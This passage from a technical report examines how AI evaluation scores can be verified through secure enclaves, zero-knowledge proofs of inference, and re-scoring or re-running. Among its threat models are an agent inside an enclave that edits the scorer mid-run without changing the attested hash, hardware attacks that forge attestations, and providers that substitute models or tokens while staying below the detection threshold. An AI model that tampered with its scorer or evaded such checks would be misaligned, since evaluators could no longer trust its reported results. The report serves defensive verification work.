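A further stage protects people who use the model after the audit. The developer loads the model into another enclave, which stops running if the model's hash differs from the audited model's. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. This would prevent a developer from showing the auditor one model and selling another.

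Customers of the largest developers cannot make this check today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee models in use, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any enclave-protected service, and that Google does not offer one through its interface for Gemini. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that developers may also change their models more often than anyone audits them. Any change to the weights gives the model a new hash, so the old audit result no longer applies to it.

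The protocol also has gaps that a deployer would need to fill. Its published listings omit protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need. The signed result is one aggregate figure, so a regulator who disputes the result of a single task cannot check it unless the enclave also signs the root of a Merkle tree of the outputs. The signed statement also doesn't show how many times the audit ran. The operator cannot repeat an audit alone by starting a new enclave, because the new enclave has new keys and cannot decrypt the old files. But a developer and an auditor who cooperate could send their files again and publish only the best result. Using a run number from an outside registrar as the nonce would make the missing runs visible.

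### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The three benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), a summarisation test and ToxicChat (conversations that include attempts to make a chatbot misbehave), with 500 prompts from each. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves required them to run the model on ordinary processor cores. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

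| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Per token, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12). It costs 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without an enclave ($2.61), and those cores cost about 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 as the enclave's own cost relative to a GPU, which is less than half the ratio its table implies.

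The protection itself slows the model by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second. The price doubles mainly because the enclave must run inside a larger rented machine, and the rest of the gap comes from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version on GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about 5 times, but they did not build one.

At the measured speeds, 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Agents generate far more text. If each of 500 tasks needed a million tokens, one such enclave would take more than eight years to finish.

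Compression also affects what the attested score means. With 500 questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the differences among the first three rows could easily be due to chance. The 7.5-point gap between the enclave and the GPU is probably real. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the lower precision and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

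In an optional first stage of the protocol, an enclave compresses the full model and attests that the compressed model came from it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one. But the attestation doesn't show that the two models would get the same score. In the running example, 7.5 points is more than twice the distance between the score and the pass mark.

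### The double-blind test of Gemini

A larger trial used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that two outside organisations had tested it in an enclave. Trask and colleagues describe the method.

In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used MLCommons prompts from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google Cloud supplied a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology, with one NVIDIA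 H100 GPU running in its confidential mode. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. An earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI used no secret material, since it ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset.

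Even when the weights and prompts are hidden, either side's code could copy the other's secrets out of the enclave, so PySyft runs code only after both sides have approved it. Either side may hide parts of its code, and the tool syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The reasoning is that even secret inference code consists of ordinary operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays. The side that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

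The pilot could not fully follow this procedure. Removing Google's proprietary components from the model's code would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a possible remedy, in which an enclave would run agreed checks on the secret source code, such as automated testing, AI review and proof checking, and then sign the verdicts together with the code's hash. The other side would learn that this exact code had passed the checks without having to see the code, although a check can miss a hidden channel.

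Trask and colleagues state that the system operates with "less than 5% compute overhead", a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Their paper contains no timing from the pilot and no score for Gemini. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

The pilot's main aim was confidentiality. Isaac and colleagues present it as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training, which would inflate later scores. Keeping the questions secret helps make scores valid, but it doesn't show that a reported score is correct. AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff judged them, so the enclave's attestation would not have covered the scoring. Readers of a published result would have had to trust the staff's scoring, as in an ordinary evaluation.

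The evidence about the software also had gaps. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because they require private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) summarises the internet standard for remote attestation, which separates the role of the machine that makes a statement from that of the party that checks it. In the pilot, one company developed the model, operated the machine and took part in the check.

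Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's guarantees fail only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That is less reassuring to a customer who is guarding against one of those two companies. AVERI, for example, was keeping its prompts from the company that also ran the cloud.

### Changes after the measurement

Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves might also help test very capable models on subjects such as hacking. They speculate that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching its attestation and the machine would halt at once.

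An earlier passage in the same paper gives a reason to doubt this. It warns that if an enclave runs a remote-login service, an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave has sent its signed hash. An agent running inside the enclave could also change the code. The chip measures software while the machine loads it, so a later edit to a file or to memory doesn't change the register, and a new attestation would still report the old, matching value.

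If an agent altered the scorer during task 200, the final statement would pair the correct hash with a false score. Even if a check found a mismatch, the machine would halt only if a program inside it was written to stop it.

An evaluator can design the software to make the claim more nearly true. Gloria Z recommends an image with no command shell, remote login or package manager, which leaves an intruder fewer ways to change a running system. She also describes a design by the company Tinfoil, in which a first program enforces a measured configuration file, collects attestations from attached GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. For an agent evaluation, the safest arrangement would put the scorer in a second enclave that the agent never enters. That enclave would sign the hash of the submission it received. Even this would not have caught the false Lean proof described earlier,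 because both enclaves would have run the software they attested to.

A measurement can also be incomplete from the start. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed settings that the measurement leaves out, such as environment variables and start-up arguments. In the earlier example of two runs under different time limits, an evaluator could keep the limit in an environment variable. If the measurement left that variable out, it would be the same for a 30-minute limit and a two-hour one.

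### Records of agents, and audits in several stages

Sokolov's experiment applies attestation to an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. Everything in the package comes from the agent's own software, so the package can be valid even if the operator has swapped the model. Sokolov's design hashes the recorded outcome and combines the hash with a nonce. A security chip then signs the combination together with its boot registers, one of which also holds a measurement of the model.

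Sokolov tried four cases. A good record with a fresh nonce passed. When he changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the expected value. An old statement presented under a new nonce failed, and so did a false outcome attached to a genuine statement.

The experiment shows that the steps work together, but gives no evidence about real hardware. A program on one workstation imitated the security chip, an arbitrary hash stood in for the model, and the evidence package was synthetic. The design detects a swapped outcome only if someone swaps it after the chip has signed. If the agent's software reports a false outcome before then, the chip will sign it.

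Such statements have no settled format yet. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a receipt, signed by the software inside the enclave, that links a model, its input, its output and the state of the machine. The March version was due to expire on 2 September.

Real audits may need several statements that depend on one another. A developer may hold the weights, an auditor the code and a third party the questions, and one enclave's output may be another's input. Existing systems use a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, a framework presented at ICML 2026, instead offers reusable attested steps that the parties can chain. Its examples are a confidential benchmark, a service that attests to a model's tested capabilities, and a check in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. Its prototype runs the confidential benchmark end to end on Intel TDX.

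Composing steps this way saves work, but every audit built on the same platform shares its faults. Cove's prototype uses software called dstack. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reported that the production image contained a program that lets the host send commands into the virtual machine, and that code running before the main application could leak secrets under the default key-management set-up. The reviewers had not fully examined the key-management service and recommended another audit of it. The developers may have fixed these faults since.

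### Attacks on the hardware

An operator who breaks the chip's protection could forge an attestation and publish a score of 425/500 beside the correct hashes of the model and the test without running the evaluation.

In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Researchers used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. They could then run AI workloads without protection on NVIDIA GPUs that were supposed to be in confidential mode. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

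A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to block chosen writes, so the memory keeps its old data. Intel's and AMD's encryption does not detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the technology used in the Gemini pilot, the researchers switched a protected machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the board costs less than $200, the effect on AMD's version is more limited, and no simple software patch is possible.

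Both attacks need physical access to the server. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise, and *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models on the same Intel and NVIDIA hardware, excludes them too. A remote hacker cannot install a circuit board, but the machine's operator can, and the reason for using an enclave is to keep the operator out. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* nevertheless repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

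One proposed defence is to have an organisation vouch for particular machines, as in *TEE Anchor* (2026). A verifier could then reject a genuine chip in an unknown location. This helps if the organisation has no stake in the score.

Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one disclosed in April 2026. Modified start-up firmware, which the cloud operator controls, skips two calls that should lock the chip's internal memory routing. The chip's security processor then tries to set up a table of access rights, but its writes are lost and it still reports success. The attack worked every time on the AMD processors tested. It let the researchers forge attestations and switch on debug mode after a genuine attestation. AMD has released fixes.

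Fixes help only if a verifier can tell which machines have them. Trask and colleagues argue that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version, because the version helps determine its signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) contradicts this for the first generation of AMD's SEV-SNP processors. It describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which the chip derives the signing key for each firmware version. An attacker with that secret could run old, vulnerable firmware and sign as if it were up to date. The result does not apply to the Intel processor in the pilot.

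A connection to an enclave can be insecure even if the enclave itself is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A user could verify a genuine enclave but then encrypt data to a different, compromised machine, because attestation checks the software, not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this diversion. In a double-blind evaluation, such a diversion could expose the secret questions.

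Side channels can also expose the same secrets. The operator cannot read encrypted memory but can observe which parts of it a program uses, how long operations take or how much traffic leaves the machine. Gloria Z mentions Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors work ahead on instructions, and an attack that lowered a chip's voltage to cause errors that leaked keys. Besides breaching confidentiality, as a leaked test question would, a leaked signing key makes every later statement from that chip untrustworthy. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their security claims.

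### The chip maker and very large models

Even without an attack, everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who can use its certification keys can create a valid attestation for software that never ran, even without a chip. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the processor's own firmware, because its source is closed. Trask and colleagues reply that this firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. This is a good answer to concerns about the operator, but using the same firmware for everyone does not protect against the manufacturer or a government that can put pressure on it.

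Census Labs studied early versions of the pilot's Google Cloud machines, which had Intel processors and H100 GPUs. It found that the main attestation steps worked as expected, but that nobody can independently verify some of the firmware and that the signing process concentrates trust in the vendors. Gloria Z considers this the hardest remaining problem and sees some hope in open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which some commercial products already use. An open design lets people check what the chip should do, but a buyer still can't easily confirm that the factory built it that way.

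The size of frontier models is a more immediate obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Each GPU has to attest to its configuration before the others can trust it, and the links between machines need encryption. The final statement has to cover every device, because one unprotected machine could leak the weights or return false intermediate results.

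Both completed trials used models small enough for a single machine, and Llama also had to be compressed. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's enclave support did not extend to multiple GPUs. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many machines.

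## Can a score be checked by proof or by running the test again?

Two kinds of check need no special hardware. A developer can prove mathematically that a committed model produced the recorded answers, or someone else can rerun all or part of the evaluation.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a language model, the secret is its weights, W, and the procedure runs as follows:

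1. The developer publishes a commitment C to the weights.
2. For each task i, the developer runs the model on the public question xᵢ and gets the answer yᵢ.
3. The developer computes a proof that some weights W match C and that yᵢ = F(W, xᵢ, r). Here F is the exact procedure for running the model, and r is the random seed for choosing among likely words.
4. The reader checks the proof against C, xᵢ, yᵢ and r, without seeing W or running the model.

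A developer who picks the seed can keep trying seeds until the model passes. If a model passes a task half the time, ten tries will produce at least one pass 99.9% of the time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

To build the proof, software turns F into a very long list of equations, and the developer commits to every intermediate value. Random spot checks then replace a full rerun of the computation. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and an old test for matrix products shows why spot checks are enough. To test whether AB = D for matrices with n rows and columns, one can pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Dv. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If D is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems use more elaborate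 tests of this kind that also work on committed values. They derive the random choices from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't adjust the values afterwards.

In arithmetic modulo p, two integers that differ by p count as equal, so a developer could change the computation and still pass if values grew large enough to wrap around. Sable uses a prime just below 2³¹ for speed, and a single sum inside a large model can reach 2³⁰. Solberg therefore had to show that no equation's values ever wrap around.

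The last step turns 500 proven answers into a proven score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to do this. The developer can publish all the proofs in a bundle and let readers count the correct answers themselves. This takes little extra computation and lets readers look for other patterns, such as worse results for one group of people, but it exposes every answer. Alternatively, the developer can keep the answers hidden and publish a further proof that all 500 proofs are valid and that the count is 410. This takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the counting code.

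### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such a score end to end, using a toolkit called EZKL. It worked for many kinds of model, but only small ones. A proof took 0.1 seconds for a 30-parameter regression, 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters, and 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) for nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters. The nanoGPT proof also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Because each generated token needs its own proof, 500 one-letter answers would have taken 16 days on one machine, although the proofs can run in parallel. Memory was the main limit. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that on a machine with 64 gigabytes, EZKL could not handle a layer wider than 512 numbers.

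Later systems are specialised for language models and run on GPUs. The largest model in the published results is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and outside collaborators proved replies from it with FlashProve, which they released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU handles about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, by Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast.

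| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |

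The zkLLM figures come from a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The rows come from different machines, so they give only a rough idea of progress. The company Attestable has also announced fast proofs, but it has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

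Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 500 of them would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. With FlashProve, 500 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 78 minutes to prove and nearly two and a half hours to check on 24 processor threads. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model to compute the same tokens, and FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time that ordinary software needs to process the same text.

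Neither proof system can cover a long agent run. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the longest proof Solberg reports covers 16,384. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the model's weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a reader could reconstruct them. This is harmless for open models such as Qwen, whose weights are already public, but a secret model's weights could be reconstructed after about 38 evaluations of 500 tasks each.

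### The proven model is a slightly different model

These proofs need exact integer arithmetic, but companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. A designer therefore builds an integer version of the model and proves statements about that version. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scores 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. The two versions rank a different next token first at 13.7% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text.

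An evaluator can accept the lower score, but the proof then supports claims about the original model only if the developer also serves the integer version to customers. Solberg wrote software to serve the integer version. It generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once, and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

If a company keeps serving the floating-point model, honest replies can fail the check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 stored floating-point replies with FlashProve's integer model, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. The disagreement rates Solberg quotes for FlashProve, 6.8% and 9.4% per token on two sets of text, make this unsurprising. At 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,100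 attempts.

Under FlashProve's default rule, a proof covers only one generated token. That suits a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but it would leave nearly all of an essay unchecked. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts some deviations, but a reply that isn't the model's own choice can then pass.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but someone still has to establish which model the commitment belongs to. Ticong notes that a customer who gets the commitment only from the service under suspicion has no independent way to identify the model. For open weights, Solberg's design lets anyone recompute the commitment from the published files. For a secret model, the evaluator could vouch for the commitment used in the test, and a customer could compare it with the one the service uses.

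South and colleagues suggest random challenges for this second comparison. A customer picks an old reply, and the provider has to prove that the tested model could have produced it. Suppose the provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. One random challenge has a 10% chance of catching this, and 30 have a chance of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The provider can answer users immediately and compute proofs only for the challenged replies.

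The proof also doesn't cover the choice of questions. The developer may have trained the model on them, or proved the scores of 27 variants and published only the best. South and colleagues concede that a proven evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself.

When an agent does the work, a further gap is that the proof may not cover the results of programs the agent runs. Each result becomes part of the input to the agent's next step, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explicitly excludes the truth of such results from its proof. In the running example, an operator could tell the agent that a broken repair had passed its tests. A proof would correctly show that the committed model responded to this false report by stopping and submitting. The scorer is also a program outside the model. Proving that code ran correctly and passed its tests would be much harder than proving a one-letter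 answer, so a reader would normally take the proven output and run the scorer again.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Re-running avoids most of this mathematics, but two honest runs can disagree.

One cause is deliberate randomness. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Recording the seed helps, but Sokolov cautions that the seed is enough only if the random-number generator starts afresh and uses a fixed algorithm. Otherwise the record must also include the generator's internal state.

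Always taking the likeliest token removes the randomness but not all of the variation, because floating-point addition depends on the order of the numbers. The format BF16, common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

More precise formats have the same problem, but with smaller errors. A GPU splits each long sum into parts, and the split can depend on the chip, the software version and how many requests the GPU is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

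Small differences between runs matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. They can then reverse the order of the two, and because each token depends on the ones before it, one changed token can alter everything after it. If this happened at one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer would be identical only about 37% of the time. An agent might take a different action and get a different result. A checker that required identical text would therefore reject many genuine records.

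### Comparing within a tolerance

It is better for the verifier to give the model the question and the recorded answer together than to have it write the answer again. The verifier then checks whether the recorded token at each position was a plausible choice. An early difference can't affect later positions because the model always continues from the recorded text.

This is also much faster, since a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. In Solberg's timings of an 8-bit Qwen2.5-32B, the model read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds and wrote about 25 tokens per second, so reading was about 350 times as fast for a single request. With 32 requests at once, reading was about 17 times as fast.

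The verifier can also compare the model's internal values, which differ between models even where the text is the same. Storing all of them would take too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses them into a fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, it gives similar results for similar values, so small rounding differences don't cause a mismatch. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, against 262 kilobytes for the uncompressed values. For 500 answers of 200 tokens each, that is about 0.8 megabytes instead of 819. Another method, DiFR, repeats the choice of tokens with the recorded seed. Song considers both methods effective when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the conversation and the seed. A customer of a closed service has only part of the text, though an evaluator with privileged access might have all three.

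If the tolerance is too tight, honest runs on a different GPU fail, but if it is too loose, a cheaper model with similar values passes.

Song tries to combine a tolerance with a proof, so that outsiders can check a closed model that runs in ordinary floating point. The provider commits to the weights in advance and to the intermediate values of each reply. A hash then selects small blocks of the computation, and the provider proves that each selected block is correct to within a permitted rounding error. If at least a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is at most

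(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance of success per attempt is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of succeeding.

The weak point is the threshold, σ. Song acknowledges that at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still pass the check. In an evaluation, replacing one token could be enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the amount of proving work about 6.6 times, but still doesn't protect against the replacement of a single token. The design is aimed at providers that want to save money on a large scale, rather than a developer who wants to improve a score.

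It seems to reject honest runs rarely. Across five models, Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows of other operations. But if the blocks were independent, their true false rejection rate could still be about 1.6 per million. A reply with 315 samples could then fail about once in 2,000, far more often than Song's target of about once in a million. The complete proof is still slow. It takes 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in a setting with fewer samples.

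*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* speeds up verification by checking random samples of the computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a few paths through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The samples came to about 3.4 megabytes, and checking them took 12 milliseconds. A single check gives weaker assurance than a full proof, so the method suits an auditor who can send many queries.

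### Which model is behind the interface?

A provider can save money in many ways without changing its model's name. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower numerical precision, pruned or distilled weights, and altered prompts. Song adds routing to a smaller model under load, a smaller reasoning budget, and cached answers to similar requests. An evaluator who sees only text can try to detect these changes statistically.

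Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect that a model has been compressed. In Solberg's tests, compressing Qwen2.5-32B to an 8-bit format lowered its MMLU score from 83.2% to 83.0%. An evaluator comparing two independent sets of answers would need more than half a million questions in each to detect that gap reliably. But the two versions' most likely next tokens differed at 4.5% of positions. An evaluator with a reference copy could detect the compression within a few hundred tokens, provided ordinary rounding causes far fewer differences.

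Partial substitution is harder to find. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a model that passes 72% of the tasks instead of 82%, the overall score falls by only one percentage point, which is less than the ordinary sampling error on 500 tasks. Comparing many answers to the same prompts gives more information than comparing scores, but it only shows that two sources of text differ, which could be due to a cheaper model, a new system prompt or a software fault. If the provider recognises the test queries and answers them with the advertised model, the test does not show how it handles other customers' requests.

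The best-known dispute over substitution began in April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, near the top of the leaderboard. A note in the announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The weights Meta released for download were a different version, and users soon noticed that the two behaved differently. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published thousands of the head-to-head results, changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked far lower.

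Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It also denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software to the new models.

The votes may have been genuine, in which case a record of them would have passed every integrity check. The problem was that the score came from a different model than the one people could download. Meta could have made the difference obvious by publishing a hash of the tested weights beside the score. Outsiders could still settle this by running the released version, but with a closed model they would have had to rely on the interface.

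### Re-scoring, regenerating and repeating

Someone who doubts a recorded score can repeat part or all of the evaluation. Re-scoring runs the scorer again on the saved outputs. Regenerating sends the saved inputs to the model again, or has the model read the saved answers as described above. A full replication starts each agent from scratch in a new environment.

| Check | Cost for 500 tasks | What it can expose | What it can miss |
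|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring saved outputs | 500 runs of the tests, with no calls to the system under test | Changed verdicts, a changed scorer, counting errors | Outputs that came from another model or from copying |
| Reading saved answers through the model | One fast pass per model call, with access to the weights | Edited answers, a different model or precision | False results from tools, runs left out of the record |
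| Generating new answers | About the same model time as the first run | A model whose answers have changed | Small changes hidden by random variation |
| Repeating whole agent runs | The full original cost for each repeat | Lucky passes, dependence on leftover files or on one machine | A few altered verdicts, an exploit that works every time |

Re-scoring is the best check for the earlier case of 15 altered verdicts, and it takes the least work. If the scorer always gives the same verdict on the same file, re-scoring finds all 15. A new run of the whole evaluation would probably score about 82% instead of the recorded 85%, but the standard error can be up to 1.7 points for each score and up to 2.4 points for the difference between them. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Averaging many new runs would reduce their error but not the error in the original score, so replication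 alone might never show whether the recorded score was altered.

A scorer that is itself a model may give a different verdict when run again, and some graders can't be run again because they need a live service that no longer exists. When a verdict does change, as it did for some recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam, re-scoring doesn't show why.

An evaluator can check each model call in an agent run against the recorded conversation, including the tool results, without rebuilding the environment. This would expose a command that somebody later inserted into the transcript. Because the check takes the tool results as given, only a new run in a real environment or an independent record of the original run can expose a false one.

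A new run is also the only one of these checks that shows how dependable the system is. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, even an accurately recorded pass is a poor guide to the next result. Five independent repeats would all succeed only about 3% of the time. Repeats are expensive, though, and may not match the original conditions, because websites and packages change and providers withdraw models. An evaluator with a limited budget could re-score all 500 outputs, check the model calls behind a random selection of them, and repeat only the tasks whose results decide whether the system reaches the pass mark. The evaluator should set the rule for choosing those tasks beforehand, because repeating only the failures would give the system extra chances to pass.
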